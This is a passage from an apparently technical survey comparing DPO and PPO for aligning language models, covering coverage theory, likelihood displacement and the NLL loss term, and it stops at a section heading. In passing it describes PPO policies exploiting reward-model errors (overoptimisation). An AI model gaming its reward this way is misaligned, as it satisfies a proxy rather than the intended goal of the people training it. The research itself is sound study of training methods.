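DPO can reach every PPO solution because any policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss. To see why, consider that any policy defines a log-ratio reward whose reward-model loss equals the policy's DPO loss, so the lowest DPO loss can't be below the lowest reward-model loss. Conversely, any best-fitting reward has an optimal policy, given by the formula with the partition function $Z(x)$. Because $Z(x)$ cancels within each pair, that policy's DPO loss equals that reward's loss. The two minima are therefore equal, and the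 policy reaches the lowest DPO loss.

To show that DPO has additional solutions, Xu and colleagues use three responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and again one pair, $y_1$ over $y_2$. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

which is lowest whenever $b = 0$. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises it. PPO's optimum multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, so it keeps $y_3$ at exactly 0 for any finite reward.

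The counterexample requires a response with probability 0 under the reference model. A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so apart from rounding, no finite response has probability 0. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, also note that DPO's implicit reward is undefined where the reference probability is 0. Without zeros, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the exact PPO optimum when its log-ratio is used as the reward. The two methods then have the same set of solutions, provided that the reward model can express any reward.

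If the reference probability of $y_3$ is one in a billion instead of 0, the difference between the methods is one of degree. With $\beta$ at 0.25, a reward model would have to score $y_3$ about 5.6 points above $y_1$ for PPO's optimal policy to make $y_3$ nine times as likely as $y_1$. A reward model could make such an error, but it would be a severe one. The DPO loss, by contrast, is the same whether or not the policy favors $y_3$ this much.

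Xu and colleagues' small synthetic test is more relevant to language models than the theorem, because the reference probabilities in the test are not 0. They trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and the preference pairs covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. The problem can therefore occur in ordinary training, though one toy example can't show how often.

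### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn the problem of unseen responses into a comparison of guarantees. Their central concept is coverage. They take the case where the pairs come from the reference model, and define global coverage as a limit $C$ on how much more likely any policy can make any response:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for all } \pi, x, y$$

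This holds if the reference model gives every response a probability of at least $1/C$. If DPO's implicit reward also has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on responses drawn from the reference model, the trained policy falls short of the best value of the objective by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if every learned reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$. The limit therefore has to hold only for policies within that divergence. The $C$ for these policies is never larger than the global one and may be far smaller.

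Song and colleagues also show that DPO has no guarantee when global coverage fails. They criticise Xu and colleagues' counterexample for assuming noiseless preferences, which imply unbounded rewards, and for letting DPO's implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong. In their own construction, the reference model gives $y_3$ no probability, and the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are only slightly too low. The probability that $y_1$ and $y_2$ lose goes to $y_3$. If both rewards are 0.01 too low and $\beta$ is 0.1, $y_3$ receives 9.5% of the probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, so the objective is minus infinity.

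That construction also contains a reference probability of exactly 0. For a real language model, the constant $C$ is finite but so large that the guarantee for DPO is true but useless. A nonsense string of 100 tokens, each with a 1% chance under the reference model, has a probability of $10^{-200}$. DPO has no limit on how much it can multiply that probability, but with rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, PPO's exact optimum can multiply the probability of any response by at most $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which leaves the string practically impossible.

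By contrast, the theory doesn't distinguish between the methods in the example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A policy's KL divergence from the reference model can be at most 2.3, which it reaches by putting all its probability on $y_3$. A reward model with scores up to 2 and $\beta = 0.25$ gives a limit of 16, so the limit excludes no policy. Coverage explains an advantage for PPO when the risk comes from very improbable text, but not when the reward model overrates a fairly common kind of response.

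The guarantee also depends on bounded rewards. Song and colleagues concede that their counterexample would make reinforcement learning fail too if the reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score, but they consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. Even with a bound, the $C$ for nearby policies can be very large, since a policy can make a rare response far more likely while keeping the KL divergence small. Song and colleagues conjecture that online methods need more than coverage of the optimal policy. Raheja and Pochhi describe that coverage as the only requirement, which Song and colleagues did not prove.

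Raising the probability of an unseen response can also be right. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, with a reward that was a linear function of those numbers. The preference pairs covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. DPO and an online method both raised the probability of the best response while lowering that of the chosen responses in the data, because the linear pattern made it possible to infer where the reward was highest. In another simulation, with 500 unrelated responses, DPO could not infer anything about the unseen half, but the average probability of that half still went up. Whether lower probabilities for chosen responses are a fault therefore depends on whether the probability moves to better responses.

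Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO to test whether its absence explains DPO's weakness. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs, and also samples unlabelled responses from the current policy to measure and penalise the KL divergence. It uses no reward model. They compared HyPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models from 2023 and three random seeds. At 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% and lowered the KL divergence from 45 to 27. At 2.8 billion, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the divergence from 69 to 49.

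On Llama 3 8B, the gains over DPO were smaller. HyPO scored 30.7% against DPO's 28.4% on the version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for length. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, HyPO scored 8.09 and DPO 7.75, while the starting model scored 8.10.

These results are good evidence that controlling the policy on its own samples matters. But HyPO's win rate on summaries was still lower than a win rate that earlier work reported for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that the learned reward function may generalise better than DPO does, which coverage alone doesn't explain.

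### Scoring may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that a reward model is easier to learn from preference pairs than a policy is. They give the example of a maze, where checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but producing one requires choosing the right direction at every junction. Computer scientists call this difference in difficulty a generation-verification gap.

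A similar difference exists in language models. A reward model scores a finished response once. The policy has to choose the next token with all possible endings in view, because under the shared objective the optimal probability of a token is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t, z \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{\,r(x,\, y_{<t},\, y_t,\, z)/\beta}$$

where $z$ runs over all the ways to finish the response after $y_t$. Even if $r$ is a simple rule, this sum can be complicated. DPO has to learn the complicated function straight from the pairs. With a reward model, training can learn the simple rule from the pairs and leave the rest to PPO, which needs computation but no further labels.

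This would explain the difference without contradicting the data-processing inequality. The reward model adds no information about preferences, but neural networks tend to find simple functions when several fit the data, and a simple reward is often a better guess than a complex one. PPO then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting the preference pairs directly would give the same result if the search were confined to those policies and the network could represent them. Nobody has a practical way to restrict DPO to them directly.

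Using Pythia models and Reddit summaries, researchers fitted three kinds of reward to the same preference pairs: a standard reward model, a sum of token log-probabilities, and DPO's log-ratio to a reference model. The standard model ranked held-out pairs most accurately and the DPO reward least. The order was the same when they used each reward to choose the best of many new summaries. Standard reward models much smaller than the policy chose about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging these summaries doesn't take a complicated function.

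They also tested whether the advantage disappears when writing a summary is no harder than judging one. Their online method was DPO, rather than PPO, on newly sampled responses labelled by a reward model trained on the original pairs. On ordinary summaries, its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's. When they limited the summaries to two words, the gain shrank to about one point.

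In another test, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary appears, in order, in the new one. To score summaries correctly, a reward model would have to encode the human summary, and a policy that encoded it could write it out. The online method brought no improvement in this test. A further pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

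Both results fit the hypothesis, but each has another possible explanation. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the preference pairs cover them better, and the coverage argument would also predict a smaller gap. For ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict the overlap with a human summary it wasn't given for new posts, and an inaccurate reward model would remove the advantage under almost any theory.

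Swamy and colleagues' strongest argument against coverage as a complete explanation is that a gap remained between their online and offline runs, even though both used the same optimiser and form of regularisation. Nearly tripling the number of prompts with reward-model labels hardly helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples just make optimisation easier. The generation-verification hypothesis predicts that the gap should close once DPO has enough preference pairs to learn the policy everywhere. That prediction is untested, but on ordinary summaries the gap stayed roughly constant at every dataset size they tried.

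### When the policy can't express the reward

The original derivation of DPO assumes a policy that can assign any probability to any response. A language model can't do this because it has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so its log-ratios can express only some rewards. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that if the true reward is not among them, DPO converges to the closest one the model can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

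In one constructed example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Making the first response more likely than the third requires a positive $\theta$, which lowers the probability of the second response, the one with the highest reward.

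Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first response's reward is higher by 1, so annotators prefer it 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO reproduces that rate by setting $\theta$ close to 1.

| Policy at $\beta = 1$ | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly comparing rewards 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
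| DPO, mostly comparing rewards 2 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Exact optimum, reward model correct | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In this example, DPO makes the policy worse than it was at the start, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. With the same annotator preferences, it would improve the policy if most of the comparisons were between the first and second responses. PPO does better with the restricted policy because it looks for the value of $\theta$ that earns the most reward after the penalty, while DPO looks for the value that best reproduces the comparisons.

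Every response in this example starts with a probability of one third, so global coverage holds with $C = 3$. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't enough for DPO to find the best policy. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes an accurate implicit reward that this policy can't express.

PPO's advantage here depends on an accurate reward model. With unlimited data, the reward model will learn all three rewards even if comparisons with the second response are rare, but a real dataset might contain only a few of these comparisons. Large language models are also much less constrained than a policy with one parameter. They usually have more weights than there are preference pairs, so they may be able to fit all the pairs at once. The problem seems more likely to matter for small models, or when training updates only a few weights.

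Gopalan and colleagues tested a remedy called AuxDPO, which gives each recorded response an extra adjustable reward term, constrained to absorb only what the policy can't express. Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 27.1% after plain DPO and 25.4% before training. This large difference shows that DPO can be improved, but the main experiments don't include PPO, so they don't establish that limited expressiveness is the reason for PPO's lead. The extra terms might also help by absorbing label noise.

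A limited model class can hurt PPO too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPO-style training, DPO and online DPO can each do best, depending on what the reward model and the policy can't represent. If the reward model is too simple, its errors affect PPO but not DPO, which doesn't use it. If the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards but neither can express the true reward, online DPO can beat both other methods.

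Shi and colleagues also construct a case with finite data in which the true reward is sparse, meaning it depends on only a few features of a response. They prove that the two-stage method needs significantly fewer samples than DPO to learn a useful reward in this case. This supports Swamy and colleagues' idea that simple rewards favour a separate reward model.

### Which conditions favour each method

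DPO is most likely to match or beat PPO when the reference model wrote the responses in the preference pairs, when those responses cover most of the kinds of answer the trained policy might give, and when answers are short. There is also much less reason to use a separate reward model when the reward is as hard to learn as the answers themselves, or when the reward model is too small or overrates a common style of writing. In the last two cases, PPO will exploit the reward model's errors where the KL penalty is too weak to prevent it.

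PPO's advantage over DPO is larger when other models wrote the preference pairs, since those pairs may not include the mistakes the policy itself is likely to make. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, finetuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses narrowed PPO's lead, which fits this explanation. Long answers that are hard to write but easy to judge should also favour PPO, provided the reward model stays accurate on the policy's own responses.

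A developer can check some of these conditions before running PPO. The first check is to compare the reward model with the trained DPO policy's implicit reward on held-out pairs. If both rank the pairs equally well, the generation-verification argument gives little reason to expect a gain from PPO. The developer can also sample from the DPO policy and measure its KL divergence from the reference model. A large value suggests that DPO has moved probability to responses outside the data, and someone should read a sample of those responses to judge their quality.

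Most of these arguments compare exact optima, but a theoretical advantage at the optimum doesn't help if an actual PPO run ends far from it. This happened in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment, where PPO did worse than DPO even with the true reward.

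## The likelihood term added to the DPO loss

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so training can reduce it while making the chosen response less likely. Llama 3's loss counters this with a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which increases as the chosen response becomes less likely. The term adds almost no computation because DPO already computes that probability. If falling probabilities partly explain why DPO does worse than PPO on the same pairs, the term should narrow the gap.

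### How the loss and the probability fall together

Suppose both responses in a pair have 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100 under the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then lowers the log-probability of the chosen response to −110 and that of the rejected one to −140. The log-ratios are −10 and −40, the margin inside the sigmoid is $0.1 \times 30 = 3$, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.049. Under DPO's preference model, a margin of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance that the chosen response is preferred, yet that response is now about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times less likely than before training.

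In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss also falls. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses must have become more likely. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO also lowered the average log-likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses on a held-out test set.

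A fall in the probability of a long response matters because similar responses probably become less likely too. The exact probability hardly matters. A log-probability of −100 is a chance of about 1 in $10^{43}$, so the model would practically never write that response word for word, before or after training.

### Why the chosen response loses probability

If each response had its own adjustable logit, as in the earlier three-response example, a DPO step on one pair would always make the chosen response more likely. In a language model, responses share weights, so the step can fail to do this. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. To separate a chosen token from a rejected one, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector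 minus the rejected token's vector, which also changes the logits of all other tokens.

In a toy example of what can go wrong, each word's vector is a single number that measures how negative the word is, with 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector by $2 - 3 = -1$ per unit step, towards less negative words such as "Yes".

| Token | Its vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
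|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 2 | −2 | 85% | 13% |
| Never (rejected) | 3 | −3 | 5% | 0.3% |
| Yes | −2 | +2 | 10% | 86% |

The chosen answer, "No", was 17 times as likely as the rejected answer, "Never", and is now 46 times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the model now outputs "Yes". A real update also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes the chosen token's probability back up, so whether that probability rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger.

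Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They took statements that a model could agree or disagree with in one word, finetuned each model on the chosen words, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
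| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is benign, although it shows the steepest fall on Llama-3-8B. Words with the opposite meaning gained probability when the chosen and rejected words were close in meaning. Researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, conflicts between many training examples, long responses and the SFT stage, but these experiments show that none of these is necessary. Displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-word answers, with or without SFT. Training on more examples can still make it worse.

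Pal and colleagues (2024), who introduced the Smaug models and DPO-Positive, had pointed to pairs with a small edit distance, where a few changes turn one response into the other, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ in one digit. Most of the tokens in the two responses are the same and follow nearly the same text, so the loss pushes almost the same predictions up for the chosen response and down for the rejected one. Pal and colleagues demonstrated the effect in controlled settings.

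Razin and colleagues agree that similarity is the cause but measure it inside the model. Let $s(y)$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of a response $y$. Their score, CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity), is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle s(y_w), s(y_l) \rangle - \lVert s(y_w) \rVert^2$$

The score is strongly negative if the two sums point in unrelated directions, zero if they are equal, and positive if the rejected response's sum points the same way and is longer. Razin and colleagues derived it by analyzing how gradient descent changes the chosen response's log-probability, treating the hidden vectors as free parameters and setting a collection of mostly positive coefficients to one. This drastically simplifies a real network, so the test on real data is stronger evidence for the score than the derivation.

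For that test, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. For every model they tried, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores. It rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Ranking the pairs by edit distance predicted almost nothing about this change, and the likelihood rose slightly in nearly all of those groups. Edit distance may therefore matter for mathematics solutions with one wrong digit but be of little use to a developer working with ordinary chat data.

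High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the hidden vectors of current models, which mostly point in similar directions, so their sum is larger for a longer response. They filter data with a length-normalised score.

### When safety training makes a model less safe

Displacement is often harmless in general chat, where many answers are acceptable and DPO has improved plenty of models. In Song and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, chosen responses even lost probability to better ones. Mathematics problems have few correct answers, so almost any displacement is harmful.

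Two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, were trained with DPO to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. After training, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, because the training aimed only at refusal.

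In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO was therefore separating two similar texts, as it did with "No" and "Never", and probability shifted to compliant responses. These pairs came from the model being trained, which is usually the best case for DPO. Sampling from the reference model therefore doesn't prevent displacement, and may encourage it if the samples are all alike.

Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also beat the SFT term, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The result supports the Llama 3 team's observation that safety pairs worked particularly well when the two responses were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space. It is also the first sign that the likelihood term may correct a problem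 that better data would prevent.

### The combined loss and its normalisation

The general form of the remedy is a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{NLL}}$$

Here $L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, divide it by the length of the response:

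$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big) \;-\; \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

They normalise only the second part. The log-ratios in the DPO part are still sums over tokens.

The effect of the likelihood term depends heavily on whether the NLL is summed or averaged over tokens. In the pair where the chosen response's log-probability falls from −100 to −110, the summed NLL rises from 100 to 110, so a coefficient of 0.2 adds 2 to the loss. DPO's part of the loss falls by only 0.644, so the total rises and training would avoid this outcome. The averaged NLL rises from 1.0 to 1.1, which adds only 0.02. The total still falls by 0.624, so the term hardly discourages the displacement.

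Comparing gradients is a fairer way to judge the averaged NLL term. At the start of training, DPO pushes the chosen log-probability up with a weight of 0.05, half of $\beta$. With a coefficient of 0.2 and 100 tokens, the averaged term adds 0.002 to this, or 4%. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy learns the pair, while the averaged term's stays the same. The two are equal at a margin of 3.9, and above that the averaged term's weight is larger. The averaged term therefore does little at first, but keeps the chosen response's log-probability from falling once the policy has largely learned the pair. A summed term adds a weight of 0.2 from the first step, four times DPO's initial weight, so the run becomes mostly SFT.

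The Llama 3 report gives no formula for its likelihood term but compares it to the one used by Pang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta. The coefficient of 0.2 therefore probably applies to an average over tokens. If so, using the same coefficient with a sum over tokens would train a very different model.

DPO-Positive, the variant that the Bielik developers chose, puts a penalty inside the sigmoid instead:

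$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -h_\theta(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. In the worked pair, $h_\theta(y_w)$ is −10, so with $\lambda = 3$ the penalty is 30, which cancels the whole gain and returns the loss to 0.693. The NLL term, by contrast, keeps pushing up the chosen response's probability even after it has passed its starting value.

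### The ablation by Pang and colleagues

The best-known evidence for the term comes from Pang and colleagues, who tested it on three reasoning benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, and the science questions in ARC-Challenge. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 2023 model. For each GSM8K training problem, the model wrote 30 solutions. The researchers then formed up to ten pairs per problem, each with a chosen solution whose final answer was correct and a rejected one whose final answer was wrong. They included some human-written solutions as chosen ones to cover problems that the model never solved. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The labels came from known answers, so the reward was verifiable and didn't depend on anyone's preference.

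They repeated the procedure over several rounds, but the first round alone gives a clean comparison because they also trained plain DPO on the same pairs.

| Training on the same first-round data | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Plain DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then plain DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
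| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, the combined loss beat plain DPO by 11.3 points and SFT by 7.9. Running SFT first and DPO afterwards scored below even SFT alone. Starting the combined loss from the SFT model gave 73.1% again. It seems that the chosen solutions need the likelihood term during DPO, and that running SFT first doesn't replace it.

On MATH, most of the gain seems to come from imitation. SFT accounts for 4.3 of the 5.2 points that the combined loss gained over the starting model, and the remaining 0.9 is small enough to be chance. On ARC-Challenge, DPO without the likelihood term produced most of the gain. The score was 1.3 to 2 points higher with the term, but a single run on 1,172 questions can't establish a difference that small.

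Pang and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions. SFT raised both, because the solutions are similar. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the log-probabilities of the chosen solutions, especially after SFT, while the combined loss raised them and still widened the margin over the rejected ones. This fits the idea that displacement causes the poor scores. But plain DPO made the chosen solutions slightly more likely on ARC-Challenge and MATH, and it still brought no improvement on MATH, so falling likelihood can't be the whole reason for DPO's weakness on mathematics. The likelihood term may help there because it trains the model on correct solutions.

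The comparison favours the combined loss because that method had an extra setting to tune. Pang and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ and settled on 1, which is five times Llama 3's coefficient. They say it is unclear whether the term would be necessary for responses sampled from other models, or how the method would do on general instructions with no single best answer. Both doubts apply to most comparisons of PPO and DPO, which use human preferences over chat.

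### The SFT loss as a guard against optimistic rewards

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, arrive at nearly the same loss from theory. Their starting point is the problem from the previous section that many reward functions fit the same pairs, and some of them overrate responses that nobody has judged. A cautious developer would want a policy that does well even under an unfavourable choice among these functions. Liu and colleagues write this as a game in which the policy maximises and the reward function minimises:

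$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{base}}) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + L_R(r) \Big\}$$

$L_R$ is the usual reward-model loss, which keeps the opponent from choosing a reward that contradicts the pairs. The response $y$ comes from the policy, and $y_{\text{base}}$ comes from a baseline that the data cover well. The baseline is needed because preferences determine only differences between rewards. The weight $\eta$ sets how much worse the opponent may fit the pairs in order to lower the policy's reward relative to the baseline's.

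As it stands, nobody could run this on a language model. But under some conditions on the set of reward functions, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. The policy can then move second, against a known reward, and this is the shared objective that DPO already solves on paper. Its best value is $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the game reduces to

$$\min_r \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y_{\text{base}})\big] + L_R(r) \Big\}$$

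As in the derivation of DPO, we replace the reward with the policy's log-ratio. The partition function cancels again, and $L_R$ becomes the DPO loss. The remaining term is, up to a constant, $-\eta\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{base}} \mid x)$. If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, this is the summed NLL term with coefficient $\eta\beta$.

The same derivation shows that raising $\beta$ can't replace the likelihood term, because in the gradient of the DPO loss for a given pair, $\beta$ affects only the size of the step, while the likelihood term changes its direction. In the earlier three-response example, the term breaks the tie between policies A and B in favour of A, which gives the chosen response a probability of 95%, compared with 19% under B.

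Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall against any target policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ preference pairs, as long as the data cover that target, a much weaker condition than the global coverage that Song and colleagues needed for DPO. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is among the functions considered and lies between 0 and some bound $R$, and it contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$. At $R = 5$ that factor is about 22,000, so the theorem gives reason to expect the term to help but little indication of how much.

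Adding the likelihood term to the DPO loss gave a small improvement in experiments on two models of about 7 billion parameters, trained with and without the term on the same data and with the other settings unchanged.

| Test | First model: DPO | With the term | Second model: DPO | With the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
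| GPT-4 win rate against the other version | 44% | 56% | 46% | 54% |

All the differences are in the same direction, but GPT-4 judged only 150 examples for each model, and a 56% win rate on so few examples is compatible with no difference. The weight $\eta$ was also tiny, at 0.005, so the term's push equals DPO's own only at a margin of 5.3, when the policy already ranks the pair with 99.5% confidence. For chat data, then, the term seems to bring a modest gain at best.

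### Where the term hurts

The main counter-evidence comes from Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024). In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, they found that adding the NLL term lowered their models' scores, except when the SFT model was underfitted, meaning that it had not yet learned all it could from its examples. They trained the models to solve math problems over several turns, writing code and reading its output before continuing. Their version of DPO masks the tokens from the code interpreter, since the model didn't write them. On GSM8K, the finetuned Gemma-1.1-it-7B scored 77.5% before this training and 83.9% after it. Its MATH score rose by 5.1 points, to 51.2%.

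That exception suggests that the NLL term helps when a model has had too little SFT and still gains from imitation. Once the model has learned to write correct solutions, the extra imitation would add nothing, and the term would interfere with learning from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Llama-2-70B-Chat started at 55.6% on GSM8K, so it had plenty left to learn from correct solutions, while Xiong and colleagues started with a far smaller model that already scored 77.5%.

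But this explanation is incomplete. When Pang and colleagues first finetuned their model on the chosen solutions, which should have removed most of the underfitting, the term still made a difference of almost 13 points. The two projects also differ in model family, use of tools and source of SFT data, any of which might matter. The term could therefore help or hurt a new model.

The likelihood term has another drawback when the labels are noisy. Suppose a prompt has two one-token answers, A and B, equally likely under the reference model, and A's reward is higher by 1. Annotators then choose A 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximizes the shared objective answers A over 99.9% of the time, and DPO with unlimited data would reach it. A policy trained only to imitate the chosen answers would match the annotators and answer A just 73% of the time. Adding the likelihood term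 to the DPO loss with a coefficient of 0.2 gives a policy that answers A 83% of the time.

So DPO with the NLL term no longer has the same optimum as PPO. If the term is averaged over tokens, it shifts the optimum less on long responses, where each token has little weight. The conflict disappears if the chosen response is always right. This is roughly true when responses are labelled by checking them against a known answer, which may be why the term's clearest success was in mathematics. But the conflict can't explain the result of Xiong and colleagues, because they also labelled their data by checking final answers.

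### Whether the term closes the gap to PPO

None of these studies includes PPO. Pang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compare the term with plain DPO, and Razin and colleagues compare it with filtering the data. The controlled comparisons by Ivison and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues compare PPO with DPO without the term. Meta publishes no scores with and without the term. Developers kept using such terms in 2025. Ant Group's Ling models, described that March, were trained with the NLL term, and Bielik was trained with DPO-Positive. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the Bielik developers' remark that PPO brought no improvement.

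In two older studies, DPO made the SFT model worse at coding. It lowered the average coding score in Ivison and colleagues' study and left the model unable to solve CodeContests problems in Xu and colleagues' study. A likelihood term might limit this damage, but if it only brought DPO back to the SFT model's level, PPO would still be ahead in both cases.

Displacement may also explain part of PPO's 28-point lead in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment. Their DPO model became safer even when they removed pairs with two safe responses. That improvement can't come from removing bad examples, since the removed responses were safe, but Razin and colleagues' work would lead us to expect it, because two responses of the same type tend to be similar. Adding the NLL term to counter displacement would be risky on that dataset, because when both responses in a pair are unsafe, it would train the model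 to write the less unsafe one.

A direct test would compare plain DPO, DPO with the likelihood term at several weights, and PPO, all trained from one SFT model on the same preference pairs and repeated with different seeds. This would take little compute by the standards of the field. At the rate of the later Tülu 3 comparison, the DPO runs for four weights would take about 16 node-hours, less than a third of one PPO run. The test should include both chat and mathematics, and at least two amounts of SFT, to settle the disagreement between Pang and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues.

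Even if the result is favourable, DPO with the NLL term still differs from PPO in that it doesn't use responses sampled from the current policy. The NLL term raises the probability of responses in the dataset, and may also raise that of similar ones. PPO samples responses from the policy and scores them, and HyPO, Song and colleagues' variant of DPO, samples them to measure the KL divergence. If the policy has drifted towards a kind of answer that appears in no preference pair, a developer can't tell from the NLL term and has to sample new responses.

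## New samples each round: iterated and online DPO compared with PPO

If PPO's lead on the same pairs comes mainly from its fresh samples rather than its loss function, DPO should catch up once it trains on fresh samples too. Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment is some evidence for this, since iterated DPO closed about 60% of the gap to PPO. Other researchers have tested the idea more directly by changing where the samples come from while keeping the loss fixed.

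### From offline to online

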